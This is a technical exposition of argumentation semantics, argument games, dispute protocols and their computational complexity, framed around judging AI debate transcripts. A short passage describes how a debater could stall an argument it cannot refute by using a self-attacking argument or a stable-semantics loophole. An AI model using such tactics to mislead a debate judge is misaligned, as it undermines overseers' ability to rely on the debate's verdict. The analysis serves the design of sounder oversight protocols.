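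- X, from Mary, attacks Y.
- Y, from John, attacks Z.
- Z, from Robin, attacks X.

If the judge accepts X, then Y is out. Y is Z's only attacker, so Z must be in. But Z attacks X, so X must be out, which is a contradiction. Starting from Y or Z leads to the same contradiction. No argument attacks its own attacker, and any two of them include an attack, so only the empty set is admissible. It is therefore the only complete extension and the only preferred one. There is no stable extension, because the empty set attacks nothing and each argument alone does not attack its own attacker.

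With a fourth person in the circle, the judge can believe the first and third speakers or the second and fourth. Bench-Capon therefore calls even circles dilemmas and odd circles paradoxes. The shortest odd circle is an argument that attacks itself. For example, if John says that everything he says is false, believing him gives the judge a reason to disbelieve him.

When a graph has no stable extension, every argument trivially belongs to all stable extensions, so sceptical acceptance under stable semantics becomes meaningless. Baroni and colleagues therefore apply the two policies only where at least one extension exists.

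An odd circle also affects arguments outside it. Let W be the argument that John was born in Colchester because he says so. X attacks W, since Mary disputes what John says. Only Z could defend W, and no admissible set contains Z, so W is undecided. Bench-Capon thinks W should be undecided, because it would be strange to trust John about his birthplace just because the person who calls him a liar is involved in a paradox.

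Bench-Capon then introduces Lesley, who has no part in the quarrel and says that John was not born in Colchester. Lesley's argument and W attack each other. When the number of people in the circle is odd, no admissible set contains W, so Lesley's argument is in the only preferred extension. When the number is even, an admissible set can side with John and include W, so Lesley's argument is no longer in every preferred extension. The verdict on John's birthplace thus depends on whether the number of people accusing one another is odd or even, which critics find absurd. Bench-Capon defends this result on the grounds that an odd circle discredits everybody in it, while an even one leaves John credible in one of its two resolutions. He grants that his intuitions come from law and that people in other fields may reasonably have different ones.

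Odd circles let a debater in an AI debate obstruct an argument they can't refute. Under grounded or preferred semantics, the debater could attack argument A with an argument that also attacks itself. If nothing else attacks that second argument, A will be undecided at best.

Requiring stable extensions creates a different loophole. Suppose P and Q attack each other, and Q also attacks X in the circle of three. If the judge accepts Q, then X is out, Y is in and Z is out. If the judge accepts P, then Q is out and the circle stays unresolved. Both {P} and {Q, Y} are preferred extensions, but only {Q, Y} is stable, so Q wins under stable semantics even though nobody has given a reason to prefer it to P.

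### What the absence of even or odd cycles guarantees

Even cycles let a graph have rival extensions, and odd cycles let a preferred extension leave arguments undecided. Two theorems make this precise for finite graphs.

A finite graph without even cycles has exactly one complete extension. Suppose a graph has another complete extension E besides the grounded one. E contains the whole grounded extension, so it must also contain some argument p that the grounded labelling leaves undecided. At least one of p's attackers, q, is also undecided in that labelling. E defends p, so some member r of E attacks q. If r were in the grounded extension, q would be out, so r must be another member of E that the grounded labelling leaves undecided. The same reasoning applies to r, so one can keep following attacks backwards. In a finite graph, this walk must return to an earlier argument and close a cycle.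 The walk alternates between members of E and arguments that E attacks, so the cycle has an even length.

In a graph without even cycles, grounded, complete and preferred semantics therefore give the same verdicts, and credulous and sceptical judges agree. But the shared verdict may be "undecided", as it is for Mary, John and Robin.

The second theorem is that in a graph without odd cycles, every preferred extension is stable. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) lists it among the basic results about cycles. To see why, suppose a preferred extension E leaves some arguments undecided. Each of them must have an undecided attacker, since otherwise E would defend it and so already contain it. Tracing undecided attackers backwards leads to a group of undecided arguments that can all reach one another along attacks and have no undecided attackers outside the group.

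If the group contains no odd cycle, its members split into two sides, and every attack inside the group runs between the two sides. Every member is attacked by a member of the other side, so each side attacks all its undecided attackers, and E attacks any others. Adding either side to E would therefore give a larger admissible set, which is impossible because E was already as large as possible. So E leaves nothing undecided.

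This theorem guarantees that a stable extension exists and that every preferred extension labels A either in or out, but different preferred extensions can still give A different labels. For example, the patch debate with C and D attacking each other has no odd cycle, yet one of its two preferred extensions labels A in and the other labels it out. A graph that meets both conditions has no cycles at all, so it gives a definite verdict, as in the previous section.

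Neither condition is necessary. If an argument without attackers attacks X, then X is out, Y is in and Z is out, so there is a stable extension despite the odd circle. If three rival explanations of a fault all attack one another, the graph contains circles of length three, but each explanation alone is a stable extension. Zhang and Liu (2026) note in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* that preferred and stable extensions always coincide in finite graphs where every attack is mutual and nothing attacks itself.

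They also prove more general conditions for agreement, and show that a judge need not always check the whole graph. Once the judge has accepted an admissible set, only the arguments that the set neither contains nor attacks need checking. If the condition holds for those arguments, every preferred extension that includes the accepted set is stable. In a long debate, most of the transcript may already be settled, so the judge would have to look for odd cycles only in the rest.

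### Accepting arguments despite an odd circle

The simplest repair is to ignore arguments that attack themselves. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes a version in which every set of arguments counts as having refuted all self-attackers, as well as the arguments it attacks. Self-attackers then no longer block the arguments they target, but a circle of three remains unresolved because none of its arguments attacks itself.

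Another approach, called stage semantics, drops the requirement that accepted arguments be defended against their attackers. It selects sets that have no internal attacks and leave as little as possible undecided. For Mary, John and Robin it gives three extensions, {X}, {Y} and {Z}. But it can also reject an unchallenged argument. Suppose that a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks itself, and nothing attacks a. Stage semantics allows a to be rejected and b to be accepted, because b then defeats c.

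CF2 avoids this by working through the graph one component at a time. A component is a largest possible group of arguments that can all reach one another by following attacks, and an argument on no cycle is a component by itself. The procedure, as Baroni and colleagues explain it, is roughly this:

- Start with the components that receive no attacks from outside.
- In each, choose a set without internal attacks that cannot be enlarged.
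- Remove the arguments in later components that the chosen ones attack.
- Split what remains into components again and continue.

An unattacked argument is a component by itself, so CF2 always accepts it, and every CF2 extension contains the grounded extension. CF2 gives the judge a choice in odd circles, as in even ones, but the judge may then accept X without accepting any argument that answers Z. CF2 also adds choices in cases the older theory already handled. In a circle of six, preferred semantics allows two extensions of three alternating arguments each. CF2 allows those and three more, each consisting of two opposite arguments. Stage2, a variant that applies the stage rule inside each component, removes the extra three.

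Under Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht's notion of weak admissibility, a set of arguments must be defended only against attackers that could themselves be accepted. Bodanza (2025), in *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa*, gives a compact definition. A set E is weakly admissible if it has no internal attacks and, once E and everything it attacks are deleted, none of E's attackers belongs to a weakly admissible set of the remaining graph. The definition is recursive, but a non-empty E leaves a smaller graph each time, so the test ends if the graph is finite.

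Testing {X} removes X and Y, which leaves Z with no attackers. {Z} is then weakly admissible and Z attacks X, so {X} fails. {Y} and {Z} fail for the same reason. Testing {W} removes only W and leaves the circle, none of whose members belongs to a weakly admissible set, so {W} passes. The judge may then believe John about Colchester, which Bench-Capon thought the judge should not do.

Bodanza compares this with cogency, a stricter notion that tests sets directly against each other. {W} is not cogent, because X attacks W and W does not attack X. The indifference to self-attackers can also fail in a richer formalism, where assumptions can support as well as attack one another. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) finds that the mere presence of a self-attacker can matter there, because it compromises the assumptions that support it.

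Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, change a different assumption. Admissibility requires one consistent set that answers every attacker, even when the attackers contradict one another. In their view, this makes the proponent give a single account that meets every objection, while the opponent may switch freely between incompatible objections. They instead call a position tenable if the proponent can answer each consistent line of attack, possibly with different replies to different lines.

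In static tenability, the simplest version, the opponent puts forward a finite set of arguments, none of which attacks itself or another in the set. The proponent may then add arguments to the original position, provided the enlarged position has no internal attacks either, and it must attack every opposing argument that attacks it. If the only argument that threatens a position attacks itself, the opponent has no legitimate move, because self-attacking arguments are not allowed. X is untenable because Z attacks it and only Y could answer Z, but the proponent cannot add Y because X attacks Y. W is tenable because the proponent can answer X's attack by adding Z.

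Static tenability covers only one exchange, while the full version continues for as many rounds as the players need. Neither side may withdraw anything, and the opponent must defend its own arguments as well as attack. W passes this test too, because the opponent would need Y to attack Z but has already committed to X, which attacks Y. A third version, strong tenability, is harder for the proponent because the opponent must stay consistent but need not defend its arguments.

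| | X, a member of the circle | W, which X attacks | An argument whose only attacker attacks itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | in no extension | in no extension | in no extension |
| CF2 | in one of three extensions | in two of three extensions | in the only extension |
| Weak admissibility | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| Tenability | rejected | accepted | accepted |

Weak admissibility and tenability differ when incompatible attacks need incompatible answers. In an example from Andrews and colleagues, Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard says he saw her leave the library by the west exit, and Mr. Green says he saw her leave by the east exit at the same time. Mrs. White says Mustard and Professor Plum were with her in the lounge all evening. Plum says Green and Mrs. White were with him in the study.

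White can answer Mustard and Plum can answer Green, but White and Plum contradict each other, so no consistent set includes answers to both accusers. Scarlett's claim is therefore neither admissible nor weakly admissible, but it is tenable because an opponent who commits to one accuser cannot also use the other.

This protects the proponent from an opponent who keeps changing the charge, but it gives up the single consistent account that an extension provides. Andrews and colleagues describe tenability as a defensive notion, meant to capture whether a claim is plausible rather than proven. Scarlett's case has two preferred extensions. In one we believe Mustard and Plum, in the other we believe Green and White, and Scarlett's claim is out in both. Preferred semantics thus gives a definite verdict against a claim that she can maintain indefinitely in the tenability game. Tenability may be the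 right standard for a defendant, who doesn't have to prove innocence, but it is too lenient for a claim that a patch is safe to install.

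## When an argument game ends and what a win proves

Andrews and colleagues define tenability through an exchange between two players. Logicians have also turned the older semantics into games. In an argument game, a proponent defends one argument and an opponent attacks it, with both drawing their arguments from an attack graph. The rules determine which replies are legal and who wins.

### The grounded game

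The game for grounded semantics goes back to Dung. Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, describes a version with these rules:

- The proponent opens with the argument in dispute.
- The players take turns, and each new argument must attack the one the other player has just stated.
- The proponent's reply must also be safe from the argument it answers, which may not attack it back.
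- The proponent may not use the same argument twice, but the opponent may.
- A player who cannot move loses.

The proponent has the burden of proof and has to defeat each objection outright. The opponent only has to cast doubt, so a mutual attack is enough.

In the patch debate with A, B and C, the proponent opens with A, the opponent answers with B, and the proponent replies with C. Nothing attacks C, so the opponent loses. If D is available and C does not attack it, the opponent plays D and the proponent loses.

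Now suppose C and D attack each other, as they did when the analyser's report and the server's log gave different version numbers. If the proponent opens with C, the opponent plays D. The only argument that attacks D is C, which is not a legal reply because D attacks it back. The proponent loses in the same way after opening with D, so neither argument is in the grounded extension.

Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* gives the standard game without the rule about attacking back. Omitting the rule does not change who can win in a finite graph. If the proponent answers an objection with an argument that the objection also attacks, the opponent can repeat the objection. The proponent may not repeat the first answer and has to find another. If a better answer exists, the proponent could have given it at the start.

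### Why the proponent may not repeat an argument

Without either restriction on the proponent, the players in a game about C could state C and D in turn forever. If the proponent may use each argument only once, a game on a graph with n arguments must end, because the proponent can make at most n moves, which allow at most n replies.

Banning the proponent from repeating arguments doesn't change whether they can force a win. Suppose they can force a win without the ban, and do so as quickly as possible. After each of their moves, there is a maximum number of replies the opponent can still make. This number depends only on the argument the proponent has just stated, because that argument alone determines the opponent's options. The number also falls every turn, so the proponent never returns to an earlier argument, since that would raise the number back to its old value. The quickest win therefore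 involves no repetition, and the ban still allows it. The ban can't give the proponent any new wins either, since it only removes some of their moves.

Banning the opponent from repeating arguments would matter much more. If the proponent could answer D with C again and the opponent could not restate D, the proponent would win the game about C, although C is not in the grounded extension. The game would then test for something other than membership in the grounded extension.

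### The credulous game

That other test is whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension. The proponent now claims only to hold a reasonable position that accepts the argument, and the opponent tries to show that the position contradicts itself. Caminada's version works like this:

- The proponent names an argument they accept.
- The opponent picks an attacker of anything the proponent has accepted so far, points out that the proponent must reject it, and asks why.
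- The proponent answers by accepting an argument that attacks it.
- The opponent may not ask about the same argument twice, but the proponent may repeat an answer.
- The proponent loses if they have no answer, or if they end up having to accept and reject the same argument. The opponent loses when there is nothing left to ask.

In *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion*, Caminada compares this to how Socrates questioned people until they contradicted themselves, and to modern political interviews. In one of his examples, a politician promises that hospital waiting lists will be gone in two years. The journalist replies that insurance fees must then go up, since the government has ruled out more money and the politician has promised not to reduce coverage. The journalist does not need to hold any view about insurance fees.

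In the dispute between C and D, the proponent accepts C. The opponent asks why D should be rejected, and the proponent answers that C attacks it. The opponent has no other question, so the proponent wins. A proponent who starts with D wins in the same way. Repeating C is harmless because one argument can answer several questions, while repeating an answered question would only waste time.

The opponent must be able to go back to earlier arguments. Recall J, that the database carries out writes one at a time, and K, that thousands of concurrent writes were carried out correctly. They attack each other, and both attack B. Suppose the proponent accepts B. The opponent asks about J, and the proponent can only answer with K. The opponent then goes back to B and points out that K attacks it too. The proponent has to reject K after just accepting it, and loses. If the opponent could only reply to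 K, their only option would be J, which they had already used.

| | Grounded game | Credulous game |
|---|---|---|
| Player who may not repeat | Proponent | Opponent |
| What the opponent may challenge | The proponent's last argument | Any argument the proponent has accepted |
| C, when C and D attack each other | Opponent wins | Proponent wins |
| A, when C and D attack each other | Opponent wins | Proponent can win |

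The two games differ in whether an argument may help defend itself. Caminada calls a set strongly admissible if each member is defended by a strongly admissible subset that excludes it. The grounded extension is the largest such set. {C} is admissible but not strongly admissible, because C's only defender is C itself.

### Winning strategies and single lines of play

A winning strategy gives the proponent a reply to every move the opponent could make and always ends with the opponent unable to move. It forms a tree that branches wherever the opponent has a choice. In a finite graph, an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it in the grounded game.

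One direction follows from the stages in which Dung's function F builds the grounded extension. When an argument enters, arguments from earlier stages attack each of its attackers. The proponent should answer each attacker with an argument from the earliest possible stage. The attacker cannot attack that answer back, because an argument from an even earlier stage would then attack the attacker, and the proponent would have chosen that one. Each reply comes from an earlier stage than the proponent's previous argument, so the proponent never repeats an argument and eventually states one that nothing attacks.

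The other direction follows by working backwards from the ends of the strategy tree. The proponent's last argument on each branch has no attackers, so it is in the grounded extension. The extension then contains an answer to every attacker of the proponent's previous argument, so it contains that argument too. Repeating this step shows that the opening argument is also in the extension.

A single line of play proves much less. Suppose someone could add this to the patch debate:

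- L: The current tests do cover concurrent writes, and the patch fails them.

Suppose the proponent opens with A, which claims that all tests pass, and the opponent answers with B, which claims that the tests do not cover concurrent writes. The proponent can then win by playing L, which attacks B and which nothing attacks. But L also attacks A, so the opponent would have won by answering A with L instead of B. Caminada gives an abstract example with the same structure.

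A proponent who wins a line has therefore answered only the attacks the opponent chose, and one who loses may only have missed a better reply. In the earlier example with three possible rebuttals at every point, the 25 arguments the proponent needs form nine separate lines, and a winning strategy must win all nine.

### Disputes that allow the players to correct mistakes

Other rules make the outcome independent of how well people play. Dunne and Bench-Capon (2001), in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, formalise a credulous game with three kinds of move:

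- Counter: either player attacks the other's most recent argument. When the proponent does this, they commit themselves to the new argument and can no longer use any argument that conflicts with it. The opponent can no longer use the arguments that it attacks.
- Backup: an opponent who cannot attack the latest argument goes back to the most recent one that they can attack in a new way. The proponent's commitments remain in force.
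- Retract: a proponent who has no answer gives up every commitment except the opening argument and starts again. They may never again assemble a set that includes the failed combination.

The dispute ends when the player whose turn it is has no legal move. A proponent whose only commitment is the opening argument has nothing to retract, so they lose if they cannot answer.

Dunne and Bench-Capon illustrate the rules with an argument x that has two attackers, y and z. Either u or v can answer y. Only w can answer z, and w conflicts with v. One possible dispute goes as follows:

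| Move | Player | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opponent | Counters x with y |
| 2 | Proponent | Counters y with v, which rules out w |
| 3 | Opponent | Backs up and attacks x with z |
| 4 | Proponent | Has no answer and retracts the combination of x and v |
| 5 | Opponent | Counters x with y again |
| 6 | Proponent | Counters y with u |
| 7 | Opponent | Backs up and attacks x with z |
| 8 | Proponent | Counters z with w and wins |

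The bad choice of v delayed the proponent's win but did not prevent it. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that all finished disputes over the same argument in the same graph have the same winner.

To see why, suppose that some admissible set S contains the opening argument. To lose, the proponent would have to abandon a combination of arguments that lies entirely inside S, because the opening argument alone is such a combination. Consider the first time this happens. The opponent has just attacked a member of S, so S contains an answer. That answer does not conflict with the proponent's commitments, because S has no internal attacks, and no earlier retraction rules it out, because this is the first failure inside S. The proponent therefore had a legal reply and could not have been forced to abandon the combination. If no admissible set contains the opening argument, the proponent cannot win, because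 the commitments at the end of a successful defence always form such a set.

These disputes can sometimes settle sceptical acceptance too. To test whether every preferred extension contains x, we can add a new argument that only x attacks and hold a dispute over the new argument. If every preferred extension of the original graph is stable, x belongs to all of them exactly when the opponent wins. This is because a stable extension without x attacks x and so defends the new argument. A preferred extension that is not stable may neither contain x nor attack it, so without this condition the opponent can win even though x is not in every preferred extension.

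The theorem says nothing about how long a dispute takes, and some can be extremely long.

### Discussions in which one win is enough

Another advantage of the credulous game over the standard grounded game is that a single win proves the opening argument is in a preferred extension, even if the opponent played badly. When the proponent wins, the opponent has asked about every attacker of every accepted argument, and the proponent has answered every question without contradiction, so the accepted arguments form an admissible set. A loss proves nothing, since the proponent may have accepted the wrong argument along the way. But if a preferred extension contains the opening argument, the proponent can always win by accepting only arguments from that extension.

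Caminada extends the game to stable semantics by letting the opponent ask about any argument that nobody has mentioned. He compares this to an interviewer who switches from banking to abortion. The game needs this change of subject because a stable extension must settle every argument in the graph, including those unrelated to the one in dispute. In the earlier example, P and Q attack each other, and Q also attacks X, one of three arguments that attack each other in a circle. A proponent can defend P in the ordinary credulous game, but in the stable game the opponent asks about X, and every answer leads to a contradiction.

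In *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, Caminada and Podlaszewski looked for a grounded game in which one win is enough to show that an argument should be accepted. Accepting an argument requires rejecting all its attackers, but a line of the standard game deals with only one of them, so winning that line should not persuade a sceptical listener. Dealing with all the attackers in one discussion may mean using the same argument several times. If the proponent can do this freely, the dispute between C and D never ends, because the proponent can defend C by rejecting D and then justify rejecting D by citing C again.

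Their solution is to stop the proponent from using their own claims as reasons until the opponent has conceded them. An argument is then in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can win at least one discussion about it. But sometimes the proponent can win only if the opponent cooperates. The proponent also has to bring up the arguments they need to defeat, which people rarely do in real discussions.

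Caminada removed both drawbacks in a later game, whose proofs appear in *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)*. The proponent claims that an argument has to hold, and the opponent replies that one of its attackers might hold. The opponent must concede an argument once all the objections to it have been withdrawn, and must withdraw an objection once they concede an argument that attacks it. The discussion ends and the proponent loses if either player repeats a claim or if both players put forward the same argument.

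Suppose A has two attackers, B (the tests do not cover concurrent writes) and E (the test database was too small). H, the stress test, answers B, and G, the run on a full copy of the database, answers E. The discussion goes like this:

1. The proponent claims that A has to hold.
2. The opponent says that B might hold.
3. The proponent claims that H has to hold.
4. The opponent concedes H, which has no attackers, and withdraws B.
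5. The opponent says that E might hold.
6. The proponent claims that G has to hold.
7. The opponent concedes G, withdraws E and concedes A.

In the standard game, the line A, B, H would already have been a win, and nobody would have mentioned E.

Each objection must target the latest claim that the opponent has not conceded. Without this rule, an opponent could leave one branch unfinished and raise the same objection in another. The repetition would end the discussion, and the proponent would lose even if A were in the grounded extension.

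At every point, the arguments the opponent has conceded form a strongly admissible set, so if the opponent concedes A, then A is in the grounded extension. But the proponent can lose even when A is in the grounded extension. In one of Caminada's examples, the proponent answers an objection with one of two arguments that attack each other, soon has to repeat it, and loses, although another answer would have won. The proponent can avoid this by always choosing the answer that the grounded procedure establishes earliest.

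### When information arrives during the dispute

All these results assume that the graph is fixed before play begins. In real disputes, people bring in new facts as they go, and a fact that helps one side may give the other side a new argument. Prakken asked which rules still give the right winner then.

He starts from the information base, which consists of the arguments stated so far, any that the players agreed on at the start, and the further arguments that these make possible. How many of these further arguments count depends on the protocol, the set of rules for the dispute. If none do and the players agreed on nothing beforehand, the information base contains just the arguments in the transcript graph. Prakken then defines two properties:

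- A protocol is sound if, whenever the proponent wins, they have a winning strategy for the opening argument in the underlying game, played on the information base.
- A protocol is fair if, once such a strategy first exists and has finitely many branches, the proponent can win every continuation in which nobody introduces new information.

A game can be fair even if the proponent is not yet winning. If the players agree on A, B and C from the start, the proponent has a winning strategy as soon as the proponent states A. The opponent can still reply with B, and the proponent is then winning only after answering with C.

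Winning also does not end the dispute, because it means only that the other side has no legal move based on the information so far. The surrounding procedure determines whether the other side can look for more information. In some civil trials, for example, an argument that neither party raised is legally irrelevant, however good it is.

One could make any protocol sound and fair by ignoring the course of the dispute and working out from the information base whether the opening argument is acceptable. Prakken preferred to avoid this because it repeats work the players have already done, is hard to explain to people using the system, and leaves no reason to have rules of debate, since the players could say whatever they liked. He looked instead for rules under which having the last word would be enough to win.

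The strictest rule allows only one reply to each move. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, notes that this can be sensible when time is short. But it is unsound when new information can arrive. Suppose both sides know that the patch's tests ran last night. The proponent states A and the opponent replies with B. The proponent then answers B:

- R: The analyser checked concurrent writes this morning, after the developers rewrote the code that handles them.

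The opponent has no answer to R, so the proponent wins. But R reveals that the code changed after the tests, which makes a new argument against A possible:

- T: The tests ran on the old code, so passing them does not show that the current patch is safe.

No argument counters T, so A is not acceptable on the information base. But the opponent cannot play T because they have already used their one reply to A. If they had known about the rewrite from the start, they could have played T immediately.

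A more generous rule lets players go back, but only to earlier moves on the current line of the dispute. Prakken shows that this rule can be unfair, even when only the arguments that people actually state count. His example is abstract, but it fits the patch debate if D relies on the server's log:

| Move | Player | Argument | Replies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proponent | A: The patch is safe, because all tests pass. | |
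| 2 | Opponent | B: The tests do not cover concurrent writes. | A |
| 3 | Proponent | C: An analyser checked concurrent writes. | B |
| 4 | Opponent | D: The log shows that the analyser ran on an older version. | C |
| 5 | Proponent | M: The log shows thousands of concurrent writes without an error. | B |
| 6 | Opponent | N: The log is corrupt. | M |

At move 5, the proponent gives up on C and answers B with M instead. The opponent defeats M with N, but N also defeats D, which relies on the same log as M. Labelling the six arguments gives N in, D and M out, C in, B out and A in. The opening argument, A, is therefore acceptable on the information base.

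The proponent ought to be able to answer D with the opponent's own argument N. But D is on the line that the proponent left at move 5, and the rule does not let them return to it from the current line of A, B, M and N. They have no other answer to N or B, so they cannot win without finding new information.

Redefining winning might make these protocols sound, but Prakken thinks they can be made fair only by working out the answer from the information base. Fairness depends on which moves a player can still make, so a rule that forbids a decisive reply to an earlier move is bound to be unfair.

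### Letting players return to any earlier move

Prakken proves that a protocol he calls liberal dispute is sound and fair. A player may reply to any of the other side's earlier moves if the reply is relevant, meaning that it changes the status of the opening move. The usual labelling rules determine a move's status, counting only the replies made so far and treating each as an attack. A player wins when the other side can make no legal move from the information base.

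After move 6 in the table, the opening move, A, is out. If the proponent now answers D with N, D is out, C is in, B is out and A is in. The reply is relevant and therefore legal, and the opponent has no answer to it. In the other example, the opponent can return to A and play T, which changes A from in to out.

The relevance rule also prevents pointless moves. Once the proponent has switched to another line of defence for the opening, the opponent may not attack the old line, because defeating an argument there would change nothing.

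The proof of soundness extracts a winning strategy from the finished dispute. If the proponent has won, the opening move is in, so every reply to it is out. Each of those replies has an answer from the proponent that is in, and the same holds further down the tree. Keeping only these answers and the replies to them leaves a strategy. The opponent cannot have an unused reply to any of the remaining answers, because such a reply would change the opening move's status and so would be legal.

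To show fairness, suppose the proponent has a winning strategy on the information base, possibly after making many bad moves. They always have a legal move in the strategy. The opponent may keep attacking the proponent's old moves outside the strategy, but there are finitely many of these, and each one stops being a relevant target once the opponent defeats it. Eventually the opponent has to attack a move in the strategy, and the proponent wins by following it.

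Prakken acknowledges that a dispute may lose focus and become harder to follow when players are free to jump between branches. His results assume that players make one move per turn and never withdraw information.

### A transcript that follows one path

An AI debate that follows a single line of rebuttal is a dispute with one reply per move. If both debaters know all the relevant arguments from the start and always choose the best attack, the player who has the last word has a winning strategy.

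When one debater knows things the other does not, choosing the best available attack is no longer enough. In the example with the rewritten code, the opponent made no mistake. T was not available when the opponent chose B, and the rules no longer allowed T once it became available. A better debater would also have lost unless it already knew about the rewrite or guessed that something like it had happened.

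A judge can correct some of these errors without changing the rules of the debate. Prakken observes that one can view a dialogue as a sequence of moves, a tree of replies or a structure of arguments and counterarguments. A judge who follows only the sequence or the replies in the table will side with the opponent, whose N has no reply. A judge who draws all the attacks among the stated arguments will notice that N also attacks D, and will accept A. Drawing the attacks doesn't help with T, because nobody stated it. The judge would have to infer T from R and the time of the tests, which a judge weaker than the debaters may be unable to do.

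If the debaters could return to earlier points, the opponent could raise T. But this would not help if the proponent had answered B without mentioning the rewrite, because the opponent would have had no reason to suspect that the tests were out of date.

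## The computational cost of deciding acceptance

After a judge has mapped the attacks among the arguments in a debate, they still have to work out which arguments survive. This takes a minute by hand for the patch debate. For a graph with hundreds of arguments, a computer may take a fraction of a second or too long to be practical, depending on the semantics and on whether an argument must belong to at least one extension or to all of them.

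For a graph of 100 arguments, the procedure for the grounded extension has at most about 100 stages. Each stage reads a list of at most 10,000 attacks a couple of times, so the whole procedure takes a few million steps. Looking for an admissible set by trying every set of arguments means testing about 10³⁰ sets. At a trillion sets a second, this would take 40 billion years, and each extra argument would double the time. Much better methods exist, but theorists expect all of them to slow down in a similar way on some graphs.

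### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the size of the input, in the worst case. Five classes matter here:

- **P** contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. By convention these count as efficiently solvable.
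- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that a program can check in polynomial time. Finding the witness may take much longer.
- **coNP** is the mirror image, in which every "no" has a short counterexample that a program can check in polynomial time.
- **The second level of the polynomial hierarchy** combines the two kinds of search. Its class Π₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that the two together pass a quick test?"
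- **PSPACE** contains everything a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It covers questions that alternate between "for every" and "there is" many times over, such as who can force a win in a game of limited length. AI debate between ideal players reaches this class.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast methods for all of NP. Most complexity theorists believe that these classes differ, and every claim below that a problem is hard assumes they do.

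Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, survey the costs for finite attack graphs:

| Semantics | Is the argument in at least one extension? | Is it in every extension? | Is a given set an extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | P | P |
| Complete | NP-complete | P | P |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete | P |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

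Grounded semantics requires no search. It gives only one extension, so credulous and sceptical acceptance are the same question, and we can answer it by building the stages with Dung's function F. Dvořák and Dunne place this question among the hardest problems in P, which suggests that splitting the work across many processors would not help much.

Sceptical acceptance under complete semantics comes down to the same computation, because the grounded extension is the smallest complete one.

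Credulous acceptance has the same answer under complete and preferred semantics. Every admissible set is contained in a preferred extension, which is also complete, so it is enough to find one admissible set that contains the argument. There may be exponentially many candidates, but a program can quickly check any one of them for internal attacks and unanswered attackers. When a proponent wins Caminada's credulous game, the arguments they have accepted form an admissible set containing the argument.

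Checking whether a set of arguments is a stable extension is also quick, since the set only has to have no internal attacks and attack every argument outside it. A stable extension that contains a given argument proves that the argument is credulously accepted, and one that omits it proves that the argument is not sceptically accepted. Deciding credulous acceptance is therefore in NP, and deciding sceptical acceptance is in coNP.

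Under preferred semantics, even checking a proposed extension is hard. Confirming that the set is admissible is easy, but the check must also rule out every larger admissible set that contains it.

### Turning a formula into an attack graph

So far this shows only that credulous acceptance is no harder than the rest of NP. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, theorists start from a problem already known to be NP-complete and translate it into an attack graph. The usual choice is satisfiability, which asks whether some way of making the variables in a logical formula true or false makes the whole formula true. Take this formula:

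(p or q) and (not p or q) and (p or not q)

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true only if all its clauses are. Here that happens only when p and q are both true. The translation produces eight arguments:

- φ claims that the formula is true.
- c₁, c₂ and c₃ each claim that the clause with that number is false. All three attack φ.
- p, not-p, q and not-q each claim that a variable has a particular value. The arguments p and not-p attack each other, and so do q and not-q. Each of the four also attacks the clause arguments for the clauses it would make true, so p attacks c₁ and c₃, not-p attacks c₂, q attacks c₁ and c₂, and not-q attacks c₃.

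An admissible set that contains φ must attack all three clause arguments, and only the arguments about variables can do that. So for every clause, the set must contain a variable argument that makes the clause true. It cannot contain both p and not-p, or both q and not-q, because they attack each other. The set therefore describes a consistent choice of values that makes the whole formula true.

Conversely, if some choice of values makes the formula true, the arguments for those values attack every clause argument, and each defends itself against its opposite, so φ can be accepted together with them. In the example, this gives the set {φ, p, q}, which attacks all five other arguments and so is also a stable extension. The argument φ is therefore credulously accepted exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

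A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a graph of 2n + m + 1 arguments, so the translation is fast. A fast method for deciding credulous acceptance would therefore give a fast method for satisfiability, and so for every other problem in NP.

If we add a fourth clause, (not p or not q), with its own clause argument c₄, each of the four choices of values makes one clause false, so no admissible set contains φ. To turn this into a question about sceptical acceptance, we add an argument that the formula cannot be true, attacked only by φ. This argument belongs to every stable extension exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so deciding sceptical acceptance under stable semantics is as hard as any problem in coNP.

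### Why sceptical preferred acceptance is harder still

An argument is in every preferred extension exactly when every admissible set can be enlarged, if necessary, to an admissible set that contains the argument. This condition has the "for every, there is" form of Π₂ᵖ. Refuting it requires finding an admissible set and then showing that no admissible set that includes it contains the argument, which is a second search inside the first.

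Dunne and Bench-Capon proved in *Coherence in Finite Argument Systems* that this double search is as hard as any problem in Π₂ᵖ, and Dvořák and Dunne give a variant of the proof. If an adversary picks the value of p in the earlier three-clause formula before anyone picks the value of q, can the formula always be made true? We can encode this question in a graph by adding an argument s that attacks itself, q and not-q, and having φ attack s.

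No admissible set contains s, so only φ can defend q or not-q against it. A set can therefore contain q or not-q only if it also contains φ, and it can contain φ only if the whole formula is true. The set {p} can grow into {p, q, φ}. The set {not-p} cannot grow, because adding q would leave c₃ unanswered and adding not-q would leave c₁ unanswered. The two preferred extensions are therefore {p, q, φ} and {not-p}, and only the first contains φ. Without the third clause, making q true would satisfy the formula whatever the adversary chose, and φ would be in both.

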